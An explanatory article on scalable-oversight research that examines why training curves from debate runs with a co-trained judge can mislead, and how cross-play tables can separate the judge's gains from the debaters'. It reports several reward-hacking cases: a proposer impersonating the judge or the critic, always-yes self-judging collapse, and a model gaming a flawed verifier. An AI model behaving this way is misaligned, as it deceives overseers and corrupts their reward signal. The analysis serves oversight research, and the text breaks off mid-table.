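# Measuring progress in AI oversight when the judge is trained along with the debaters

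## The judge, the debaters and what it means for oversight to improve

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when their tasks are too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check directly. One method is debate, in which two AI models argue about a question and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, decides who is right. The verdict serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of whatever scored well. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method. It rests on the paper's claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best way to win.

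In most debate experiments, only the debaters learn and the judge stays the same. In some, the judge also learns during the same run, with the aim of making it harder to fool. This makes progress difficult to measure, because any score then depends on both the judge and the debaters while both are changing.

### How a debate works

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about short stories, such as "Why is the family travelling together?" The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only the passages of it that they choose to quote.

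One debater defends the answer that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character who looks forward to a growing community. The other defends the answer that they hope to make money, and quotes the grandfather on his hundred million dollars. Each then writes a second speech attacking the other's first. The first debater calls the grandfather's remark a personal grievance, and the second says the talk of community is only about having children. The judge reads all four speeches, picks a winner and gives a confidence between 50% and 100%.

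Each debater's reward is the judge's confidence in the answer it defends. If the judge is 80% sure of the missionary answer, the debater on that side receives 0.8 and its opponent 0.2. The correct answer isn't used to calculate the reward. Training then makes the debaters more likely to give the kinds of speeches that earned higher rewards. Both debaters are copies of the same model, which researchers call self-play, so as the model improves, each debater also faces a stronger opponent.

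Arnesen and colleagues assigned the two answers in advance, whereas in the original proposal the debaters choose their own and may agree. Many recent experiments use a lopsided version in which a proposer answers the question and a critic attacks the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models to play both roles on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the reward instead of a person. They sampled the judge's verdict eight times per debate. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for length or format.

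The critic is used only during training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that at deployment they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard everything else. The purpose of the procedure is to improve that answer.

### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

To measure what an opponent contributes to debate, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced a comparison without one, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single expert argues to the judge for one answer, which has an even chance of being wrong. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which people score a model's answers without an opposing expert to point out the flaws. Their experts and judges were all people, many of them from New York University's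 debate team. Judges who had not read the story they were asked about reached the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued in place of the human experts, the difference disappeared.

Consultancy is arguably too easy to beat when the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore compares debate with open consultancy, in which the model argues for an answer it produced itself. Debate still led to better verdicts in three of the five debater-judge pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two.

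### What researchers count

To check whether a verdict is right, researchers need ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the judge. They often use mathematics problems and reading-comprehension questions because these come with such answers.

Suppose that a proposer answers 100 problems and gets 70 right. The judge accepts 85 of the answers, 65 of them correct and 20 wrong. It rejects the other 15, of which 5 were correct and 10 wrong. Three different numbers describe this result:

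| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | The share of the proposer's answers that are correct, whatever the judge decides | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | The share of verdicts that agree with ground truth | 75% |
| Win rate | The share of debates that a player wins, here the proposer | 85% |

The proposer's reward follows the last of these. A judge that accepted every answer without reading it would be right 70% of the time, only five percentage points below the judge in the example. Partly for this reason, Kenton and colleagues instead report the correlation between verdicts and ground truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the judge in the example, it would be about 0.34.

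Tracking any of these numbers over time requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. To measure win rates, Arnesen and colleagues ran a round-robin tournament between debater checkpoints. Each pair argued every question twice, swapping sides, because some answers are easier to defend than others. They measured judge accuracy separately, in self-play, where neither side has the stronger debater.

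### The judge's two jobs

In a training run, the judge supplies the reward, and researchers also use its verdicts to measure whether the debaters are improving. A frozen judge, whose parameters do not change during the run, can serve both purposes. If debaters from late in the run persuade it more often than early ones did, on the same questions and against the same opponent, the difference must come from the debaters (allowing for chance).

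A frozen judge may have been trained before it was frozen. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned their judge, a version of GPT-4, on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this fine-tuning, it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters.

The fixed scale measures how well the debaters persuade that particular judge, not how often they are right, and the two can differ widely. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, its reward on the judge's scale kept rising while its answer accuracy peaked and then fell. The proposer had learned to add remarks to its solutions that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

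Judge accuracy does measure correctness against the truth, but it depends on the debates as well as on the judge. Irving and colleagues demonstrated this with a small image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing the pixels, and it only had to decide between their two claims, the same classifier was right 88.9% of the time. Similarly, in the experiment on short stories, a frozen judge became about four percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained.

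A co-trained judge is one that researchers update during the same run as the debaters. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes an early example that used versions of Anthropic's Claude 2. A debater model wrote one argument for each of two possible answers, A and B. The judge gave the answers raw scores, z_A and z_B, and the main part of the debaters' rewards was the difference between them:

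r_A = z_A − z_B and r_B = z_B − z_A.

Meanwhile the judge received the correct answers to some of the training questions and learned to predict them from the arguments. The judge had therefore changed by step 50, so equal rewards at step 0 and step 50 need not reflect equally persuasive arguments. If the judge became more confident, the gap between z_A and z_B would widen and the winning side's reward would grow, even if the arguments stayed the same.

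### Why train the judge at all

The simplest response to this difficulty would be to keep the judge frozen. The main practical argument against doing so is that debaters learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training prevents this. One possible safeguard is a critic, which kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer in experiments by Kenton and colleagues. But the critic could exploit the judge as well. In preliminary runs it won almost every debate by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit its critiques to at most 150 words to keep the game balanced. A judge that kept learning could, in principle, stop rewarding a trick once it became common.

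This kind of updating has been used outside debate. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a network to predict whether a language model's unfinished answer would pass an automatic check, and used the predictions to improve the model. They kept refitting the network on fresh answers as the model changed, with extra rounds whenever its predictions on recent answers fell below a set standard. A judge of open-ended work would not have the reliable check that their network learned from at every step.

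In their theoretical analysis of debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that must finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time. If one model answers a question q with a solution x, and H only checks it, the judge can supervise questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) accepts?" An opponent who replies with y extends this to "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts?" Each further turn adds another layer. With enough turns, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a very large class that includes perfect play in many board games. However, the theorem allows the designer to choose the right H for the problem, so it assumes a judge that has limited computing power but isn't swayed by long speeches or capital letters.

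An ordinary language model has such weaknesses, so when debate fails with a frozen judge, it is hard to tell whether debate or the judge is at fault. Training can bring the judge closer to the best judging it is capable of. In the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit, for example, the judges became much less likely to check the proposer's answer for themselves once a critic joined in, and treated the critic's objections as testimony to summarise. Training might correct that habit, but it might have helped little here, because in both pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

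There are also good reasons to be cautious about training the judge along with the debaters. Irving and colleagues decided against training their classifier jointly with the players because, they argued, this assumes knowledge of the truth during the game, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. Radhakrishnan proposed, as a next step, training the judge on tasks with known answers, freezing it, and then continuing to train the debaters on a new task. That plan works only if skill at judging carries over from one task to the next. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely to keep up with more capable models than repeated updates to the source of reward, since the critic grows stronger along with the proposer.

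Anyone who trains the judge needs to know whether a rise in its accuracy means it got better at finding the truth. If accuracy climbs from 70% to 78% over a run, the training curve can look the same under three different explanations. The judge may have improved. The debaters may have started to write clearer arguments, which the original judge would have handled just as well. Or the judge and debaters may have adapted to each other, so that the judge does well with these debaters but would do badly with new ones.

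## Why the training curves of a co-trained run do not show progress

A training run normally logs the reward, the judge's loss (the error it is trained to reduce), the win rate and, where researchers know the correct answers, the judge's accuracy on the current debates. All of these numbers can improve while the judge gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they can stay flat or get worse while the judge improves.

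### Reward

In some debate designs, the average reward cannot show progress. When two debaters split the judge's confidence, as in the experiment on short stories, their rewards add up to 1, so they average 0.5 at every step. In the Claude 2 experiment, the main parts of the two rewards cancelled out, so their average was always zero. In these designs, a reward curve can only move if it follows one role, such as the proposer.

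Even then, it can rise because the judge has become more lenient. The clearest example comes from a system without a critic. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trained Command R7B, a language model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". Another model had turned each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Command R7B wrote the responses and, with the same parameters, answered the questions about them. The reward increased with the number of items passed.

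Dash and colleagues measured answer accuracy with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check by fixed rules. Accuracy fell from 73.9% before training to 55.1% by step 400, while the model's own reward rose. They call this always-yes collapse, because the model ends up answering yes to almost every checklist question, whether or not the response meets the requirement.

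The collapse is possible because one set of parameters, θ, controls both the writing and the judging. The average reward for a prompt is

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) R_θ(y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses y, π_θ(y) is the probability that the model writes y, and R_θ(y) is the score that it gives to y. By the product rule, a small change in θ affects the average reward in two ways:

∇J = Σ R_θ(y) ∇π_θ(y) + Σ π_θ(y) ∇R_θ(y).

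The first sum is the effect of the model writing more of the responses that already score well. The second is the effect of giving higher scores to responses that the model already writes. With a frozen judge, R does not depend on θ, so the second sum is zero.

Suppose the model is asked for three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel", but its response uses the word. The response meets two of the three requirements, so in the simplest version of the scheme the reward is 2/3. The model can gain the last third by removing the word or by falsely marking that requirement as met on the checklist. Both changes raise the reward equally, so the reward does not favor the better response.

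Two other things make the problem worse. First, the responses the model produces most easily are often the ones it is most likely to overrate, because the same habits shape its writing and its judging. Testing the judge on a fixed set of responses can therefore miss the errors that matter during training. Second, the training method compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once every response passes every item, they all score the same, so the reward curve is close to its maximum but the model no longer gets any signal about how to write better responses.

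A weak judge alone probably doesn't explain the collapse. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.83%, almost the same as at the start. With larger separate judges, it reached 82.41% and 84.00%, also after 200 steps. The collapsing run was longer, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the large decline appeared only when the model being trained was also the judge.

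They also found ways to make self-judging safer. They trained the model to judge using examples with known labels, and penalised yes votes on responses that had failed overall. This brought accuracy to 75.56% after 100 steps. Adding judged responses from the current run raised it to 76.27%, and taking eight votes per item instead of three raised it to 77.02%. This improved on the starting point but depended on a supply of correct labels.

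A debate judge is usually a separate model, and if it learns from correct answers, it isn't directly rewarded for leniency. Always-yes collapse is therefore an extreme case, but a milder version can occur wherever the judge's training depends partly on its own verdicts. The blog post *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* describes a toy system small enough to compare the judge's scores with the true quality of every output. Across five runs, true quality rose early and then largely stopped rising, while the scores kept going up and agreed less with true quality.

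Reward can mislead with a frozen judge too, as it did when a proposer learned to impersonate the judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes another case, where a model had to name the features behind a decision. A flawed automatic check tested only whether the named features were sufficient to explain the decision. The model learned to name far too many, and in one example it named eight when only three mattered. After 150 steps, the score from the flawed check was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

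### The judge's loss

Loss usually depends on the judge's confidence as well as its verdict. A common choice is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. It is large when the judge is confident and wrong.

A judge that is right 70% of the time but always 99% confident has an average log loss of about 1.39. If it instead gave both answers 50% every time, its loss would halve to 0.69, although its verdicts would be worthless. If it learned to be 70% confident, its loss would fall further, to 0.61, without changing a single verdict. This better calibration is useful, but the judge would be no better at finding the truth.

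*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related failure, which it calls the "safe bet collapse", when one model learns both to solve programming problems and to judge its own solutions. The model compares solutions in pairs and gives each one a score v, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The truth y is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. If the judging reward depends only on how close v is to y, the model can settle on a score near 0.5 for everything. Its scores are then never badly wrong, but they don't distinguish programs that pass from programs that fail.

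Their remedy was to give no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth. Each solution contributes

(1 − |v − y|) if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise,

and the judge's reward is the average over the pair. A correct program must now score at least 0.8, and an incorrect one at most 0.2, to earn anything. This removes the safe bet. It also means that the judge's reward before and after such a change in the formula measures different things.

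Tests determined which programs were correct, so the judge in this system learned from ground truth throughout. Access to correct answers therefore doesn't make the loss curve trustworthy by itself. A rising loss is just as hard to interpret. If the debaters get better at defending wrong answers, the judge may make more errors than it did at the start, even if it has improved too.

### Accuracy on the current debates

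Judge accuracy ignores confidence, but it still depends on how hard the debates are to judge.

Singh and colleagues describe a second failure, the "empty solution loop". If the model practises judging on pairs of two incorrect programs, it may drift towards writing empty or obviously wrong programs, which are very easy to reject. It then earns a high reward for judging them correctly, and its judging appears to improve because its programming has become worse. To prevent this, they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

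A change in the mix of cases can have a large effect on accuracy even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge decides 95% of obvious cases and 60% of subtle ones correctly. If 20% of cases are obvious, its overall accuracy is 67%. If training raises that share to 80%, the same judge's accuracy rises to 88%.

The empty solution loop depends on a single model earning both rewards. In a debate between separate models with opposed rewards, neither debater benefits directly from an easy verdict. Debates can still become easier to judge, sometimes because the debaters have improved, as the short-story debaters did with training.

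Accuracy can also rise because the judge has learned the habits of the current debaters. Suppose that debaters defending wrong answers tend to open with long summaries. A judge could learn to vote against long summaries and become very accurate on the current debates, but this rule would fail against debaters without that habit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a judge and a model updated together may simply settle into a new, better hidden form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task properly.

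The judge may also have changed how readily it accepts answers. *When does debate help a weak judge* illustrates this with a consultancy experiment using Claude Opus models. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would have an accuracy of 60.8%, because the consultant was right that often. The paper therefore favours macro-F1, which averages a score for accepting correct answers and a score for rejecting wrong ones. The same judge would score only 0.378 on macro-F1, because it never rejects an answer. But macro-F1, like accuracy, changes with the share of correct answers.

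In a training run, the proposer may improve while the judge becomes more lenient. Suppose that 70% of answers are correct at first, and that the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. Later, 90% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts 98% of those but rejects only 17% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy has risen to about 90%, which is what a judge that accepted every answer would score. If the judge's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a lower bar for acceptance could account for the whole change in its behaviour.

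### Win rate and the Red Queen effect

When two copies of the same model debate each other, their average win rate is 50% by construction. Win rates are more informative when the players have different roles, such as proposer and critic, or come from different checkpoints. But in a co-trained run, the current proposer's win rate against the current critic still compares two changing models, as scored by a judge that is also changing.

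A standard formula for contests, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the difficulty plain. It gives each player a strength s and sets the probability that player 1 beats player 2 at

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂))).

The win rate depends only on the difference between the two players' strengths, so it stays the same if both improve or decline by the same amount.

Researchers who study coevolution, in which two populations adapt to each other, call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) explains that the biologist Van Valen borrowed the image in 1973 after finding that groups of species go extinct at a roughly constant rate. If species were adapting to a fixed environment, they should get better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation was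 that each species' competitors also adapt, which erodes any advantage it gains.

Cartlidge and Bullock consider graphs of success against current opponents "effectively meaningless" as evidence of progress, because the opponents keep changing. An observer can't tell from such a graph whether the players are improving, cycling through the same strategies or drifting at random.

An experiment with simulated robots shows that a training curve can fall while the agents improve. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, evolved predators to catch prey quickly and prey to escape for as long as possible. They ran the process for 150,000 generations, using a method that discarded changes if they helped only against a few current opponents. The predators' average score against current prey declined over the run because the prey improved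 more than the predators did. Predators from the final generation scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, but only about 0.25 against prey from their own generation.

With an ordinary evolutionary method, which didn't discard such changes, Simione and Nolfi found no significant progress after 150,000 generations. They ran each method only five times, so they could have missed a small gain. Still, a population can keep adapting for a very long time without clear long-term improvement.

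One reason is cycling, which is easiest to see in rock-paper-scissors. If one population plays too much paper, the other gains by playing scissors. The first then gains by playing rock, and the second by playing paper. Every change improves results against the current opponent, but the populations eventually return to strategies they had abandoned. No single strength rating can describe this, because rock loses to paper, paper loses to scissors, and scissors loses to rock.

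A judge and its debaters could follow a similar path:

1. The judge learns to trust arguments that quote the source text.
2. Debaters defending wrong answers learn to use misleading quotations.
3. The judge learns to discount quotations and favour clear reasoning.
4. The debaters switch to clear but unsupported reasoning, which makes it worthwhile for the judge to trust quotations again.

If the judge and debaters were cycling, the judge's accuracy on current debates would rise after each of its own changes and fall after each of the debaters'. Someone who saw only part of the curve could mistake a rise for lasting progress. Cycling may be less likely when the judge learns from correct answers, because they give it a fixed target that the robots lacked. But the judge can still forget how to handle a trick that the debaters have stopped using. Researchers can look for cycling with cross-play,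 which pairs judges and debaters from different checkpoints.

A flat win rate can also mean that learning has stalled because one side is too far ahead. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) calls this detachment. If a critic wins every debate, for example, the proposer's attempts all earn similarly low rewards, which give little indication of which attempts were better. The proposer's later changes may then be mostly random.

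In games, success against familiar opponents is often a poor predictor of success against others. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which studies self-play in simulated badminton, notes that a player can be strong against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several ways of training players for a card game. The method that came first on all three measures against outside opponents finished about 18th of 20 in the playoff. That method reserved at least half of its training games for fixed opponents. An otherwise similar method without this minimum did worst of all against two outside language models.

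*Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies similar dynamics by having language models write programs that fight each other in the game Core War. Each new program competes against a growing collection of earlier ones, which encourages strategies that work against many opponents. The finished programs then face programs written by people, so the evaluation doesn't rely only on opponents from the same run.

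The points on any of these curves are not comparable, because both sides change from one point to the next. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, describe a table with one population's generations as the rows and the other's as the columns. Two entries are comparable only if they share a row or column, and scores against current opponents lie along the diagonal. A co-trained judge's accuracy curve is the diagonal of a table with judge checkpoints as the rows and debater checkpoints as the columns.

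### Five explanations for a rising curve

Besides the three explanations already given, a shifted verdict threshold or cycling could explain a rise in a co-trained judge's accuracy. More than one of these explanations may be true at once, but each implies different results in further tests.

| Explanation | What has changed | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A real gain | The judge is better at separating right answers from wrong ones | It also does better with debaters it did not train with |
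| Narrow adaptation | The judge has learned the habits of its current debaters | Its advantage shrinks or disappears with other debaters |
| Easier inputs | The current debates are easier to judge | The judge from the start of the run does about as well on them |
| A shifted verdict threshold | The judge accepts more answers, or fewer | One kind of error becomes rarer and the other more common |
| Cycling | The judge has relearned an old skill and lost another | It fails against some older debaters that an earlier judge handled well |

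## Separating the judge's change from the debaters' change

Researchers can find out how much of a rise in accuracy comes from the judge by pairing judge and debater checkpoints from different stages of training. The results form a table in which A(i, j) is the accuracy of judge checkpoint i (the row) on debates between copies of debater checkpoint j (the column). A normal training log contains only the table's diagonal, which is A(0,0), A(1,1), A(2,2) and so on.

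Successive judges in a column read the same debates, so any change in accuracy down the column comes from the judge. Any change along a row comes from the debates, because a single judge reads the debates of successive debaters.

If the judge stays silent until the verdict, researchers can fill in the table with fewer debates by giving the same transcripts to every judge checkpoint. With ten judge checkpoints and ten debater checkpoints, they need ten sets of debates and a hundred rounds of judging. If the judge can ask questions during the debate, they need to run new debates for each cell, because the saved transcripts contain answers to a different judge's questions.

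### Splitting the gain

Suppose researchers have checkpoints from the start of a run (0) and the end (1). The log gives the total gain, A(1,1) − A(0,0). To split it, they need one number that the log does not contain, the accuracy of the original judge on the final debates, A(0,1). Adding and subtracting it gives

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(1,1) − A(0,1)] + [A(0,1) − A(0,0)].

The first bracket compares the two judges' accuracy on the final debates, which gives the judge's part of the gain. The second compares the original judge's accuracy on the final and original debates, which gives the debaters' part. For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 78% and the original judge scores 77% on the final debates, the judge's part is one point and the debaters' part is seven.

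However, it is just as legitimate to use the other missing number, the accuracy of the final judge on the original debates:

A(1,1) − A(0,0) = [A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + [A(1,1) − A(1,0)].

If the final judge scores 76% on the original debates, the judge's part is now six points and the debaters' part is two. Both splits add up to eight, but they give very different accounts of the same run. The difference between the two values for the judge's part is called the interaction:

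I = A(1,1) − A(0,1) − A(1,0) + A(0,0).

The interaction here is 78 − 77 − 76 + 70 = −5. A negative interaction means that the benefits of the two changes partly overlap. A better judge can already follow a muddled debate, so it gains less from a clearer one, and the two changes together add less than the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means that the judge's change helps more with the final debates than with the original ones, as one would expect if the judge had adapted to its current debaters. The two splits agree only when the interaction is zero.

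Banks have the same problem when two forecasts of loan losses differ and the loans, the economic scenario and the forecasting model have all changed between them. Analysts usually replace one input at a time and rerun the forecast after each replacement (Mei and Lin, 2026, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*). Every order of replacement accounts for the whole difference, but the share attributed to each input depends on the order. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in economics.

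The usual remedy is to average over all possible orders. The result is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the proceeds of cooperation, and Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, built a general framework for such splits on it. With only a judge and debaters there are two orders, so the judge's share is

½[A(1,0) − A(0,0)] + ½[A(1,1) − A(0,1)].

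In the example, the judge's share is 3.5 points and the debaters' share is 4.5, with each side receiving half of the interaction. This convention is reasonable, but it hides whether the judge improved equally on the original and final debates. A judge that gained four points on both would have the same share as one that gained eight on the final debates and nothing on the original ones. For measuring progress, it is better to report the judge's gains on the original and final debates separately and treat their average as a summary.

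The method also works with more than two inputs, which is useful if the proposer and the critic are separate models and researchers want to know how much each contributed. With k inputs there are 2^k combinations of old and new, so a judge, a proposer and a critic give eight, two of which are already in the log. Mei and Lin warn that every hybrid has to make sense. If researchers doubled the length of the debates halfway through the run, for instance, the original judge's accuracy on the final debates would partly reflect its inexperience with long transcripts. Mei and Lin advise treating inputs that cannot sensibly vary on their own as a single input.

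The debaters' part can also be divided further. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a fixed model's error between a change in its inputs and a change in how those inputs relate to the correct outputs. A similar analysis for a judge could separate the effect of a change in topics from the effect of a change in how the debaters argue about them.

None of these splits establishes what caused the change in accuracy, because the final debaters learned from the verdicts of a changing judge and might have turned out quite differently if it had stayed frozen. A(0,1) is the original judge's accuracy against debaters that spent most of the run learning to persuade later versions of it. Debaters trained against the original judge throughout would probably have found more of its weaknesses. Estimating that effect would take a second training run with the judge frozen.

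### Judges trained on weaker and stronger answers

A set of experiments without debaters provides a real example of all four cells. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well a judge trained on answers from older, weaker models evaluates answers from newer, stronger ones. Their main tests used DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,000 olympiad-style math problems with known answers. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%.

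Each model answered every problem 20 times. The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so the judge couldn't identify the correct one by recognising which model wrote it. They used the same problems for the weak and the strong answers. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as correct only if it chose the right answer both times. A judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

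They trained three language models as judges, each with three methods. One of these methods was direct preference optimisation (DPO). For this, GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for each pair, and the judge learned to prefer the explanations that led to the correct verdict over those that led to the wrong one. Judge 0 trained on weak answers and judge 1 on strong answers, both from the same starting model. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, on problems that it had not trained on (the judges generally did better on familiar ones):

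| Judge | Accuracy on weak answers | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Judge 0, trained on weak answers | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Judge 1, trained on strong answers | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Judge 0 with further training on strong answers | 40.1% | 37.2% |

The study's four measures are differences between neighbouring cells in the middle two rows. In the notation used here, with 0 for weak and 1 for strong, they are:

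| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FutureProof: how judge 0 copes with stronger answers | A(0,1) − A(0,0) | −5.5 |
| RefreshAdvantage: the benefit of retraining, on strong answers | A(1,1) − A(0,1) | +7.0 |
| BackCompatibility: the benefit of retraining, on weak answers | A(1,0) − A(0,0) | +0.2 |
| CompatibilityShift: how judge 1 copes with weaker answers | A(1,0) − A(1,1) | −1.3 |

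On the diagonal alone, accuracy rose only slightly, from 39.4% to 40.9%. On strong answers, however, the judge improved by 7.0 points, but those answers were 5.5 points harder for judge 0, which cancelled most of the gain. Splitting the change in the other order attributes only 0.2 points to the judge and the remaining 1.3 to the answers, which now appear slightly easier. The interaction is 6.8 points. The Shapley shares are 3.6 for the judge and −2.1 for the answers, and neither matches what happened on either kind of answer.

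Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The diagonal gain of 1.5 and the differences of 0.2 and 1.3 could easily be due to chance. The gain of 7.0 on strong answers and the interaction are both too large to be easily explained by chance.

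Judge 1 scored only 0.2 points higher than judge 0 on weak answers, but comparing both with the untrained judge suggests that judge 1 learned more than the habits of the stronger models. Judge 1 gained 8.8 points over the untrained judge on weak answers, although it had never trained on any, and about 13 on strong ones. Judge 0 gained 8.6 on weak answers, which it had trained on, and about 6 on strong ones. So most of what judge 1 learned carried over to the weaker models' answers, and it seemed to have made no progress there only because judge 0 had already made a similar gain. Accuracy tables should include the untrained judge, since the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

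Retraining improved accuracy on strong answers in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, yet the diagonal fell in three of them. The most striking case is Mistral-24B, trained with a mixture of DPO and plain imitation of good explanations. Its diagonal barely changed, from 71.4% to 71.1%, while the judge gained 5.9 points on strong answers and lost 2.9 on weak ones. The interaction was positive in all nine combinations, which means the judges did relatively best on the kind of answers they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the gains from retraining were smaller, at 1.3 to 4.4 points.

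(The text of the study gives a RefreshAdvantage of 7.6 for Mistral-24B with DPO, but its figure and raw accuracies give 4.4. The 7.6 belongs to a smaller model, Ministral-8B, trained with the mixed method.)

A co-trained judge doesn't start from scratch whenever the debaters change, so the last row of the Llama table is closer to its situation. Singh, Xu and colleagues took each DPO judge trained on weak answers and gave it one more training pass on strong answers. This raised Llama's accuracy on strong answers by 3.3 points and kept its accuracy on weak ones. Mistral-24B gained only 0.7 points on strong answers, and Ministral-8B didn't improve on them.

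Even after this extra training, the raw accuracies of all three updated judges were about four points below those of the retrained judges on strong answers. The study concludes that the advantage of retraining from scratch largely disappears, but the near-zero values it plots are the updated judge's gains over the old judge, not the gap between updated and retrained judges. The updated judges may have lagged because they had less practice, as the retrained judges went through the strong answers three times.

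The updated Ministral-8B judge's FutureProof score improved from −1.6 to −0.4 because its accuracy on weak answers fell by 1.1 points. Its accuracy on strong answers did not change, so the improvement is not evidence that it adapted better to them. Since a difference can shrink in this way, reports should always include the two accuracies along with the difference between them.

These experiments differ greatly from a co-trained run because the stronger models were ordinary public releases that nobody had trained to persuade these judges. Their wrong answers were harder to spot because the models were more capable. Debaters rewarded for misleading a judge could lower the old judge's accuracy much further and undo more of the new judge's gain.

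### Patterns in a larger table

Two checkpoints of each side show whether the judge's gain depends on the debates. With three or more it becomes possible to see where the gain is concentrated, and whether it lasts. The following numbers are invented. They show a run in which accuracy rises from 70% to 78% along the diagonal:

| Invented example | Debaters 0 | Debaters 1 | Debaters 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
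| Judge 0 | **70%** | 66% | 62% |
| Judge 1 | 71% | **74%** | 67% |
| Judge 2 | 69% | 72% | **78%** |

Each judge does best with the debaters from the same point in training. Judge 2 is 16 points better than judge 0 on the final debates but no better on the original ones. The Shapley split between the first and last checkpoints attributes 7.5 of the 8 points to the judge, which makes the run look like an almost pure improvement in judging, even though judging did not improve on the original debates.

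Other tables could have the same diagonal. If the only change were that the debates became easier to judge, all three rows might read 70%, 74%, 78%. If the judge had improved on all the debates while the debates became harder to judge, the rows might read 70%, 68%, 66%, then 76%, 74%, 72%, then 82%, 80%, 78%. In that case, the judge's part is 12 points in either order, and the debaters' part is −4 points.

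The five explanations for a rising curve predict the following patterns:

| Explanation | Down a column: same debates, later judges | Along a row: same judge, later debaters | On the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real gain | Rises in every column, including those of much earlier and later debaters | Can be flat, or fall as the debaters improve at defending wrong answers | Rises if the judge gains more than the debates harden |
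| Narrow adaptation | Rises mainly as the judge reaches the debaters' own moment in training | Peaks at the debaters the judge trained with | Rises, while cells far from it do not |
| Easier inputs | Flat | Rises in every row, including the original judge's | Rises as much as the rows do |
| A shifted verdict threshold | Can rise or fall, depending on the share of correct answers in those debates | Depends on how the share of correct answers changes | Can rise if the new threshold suits the current answers |
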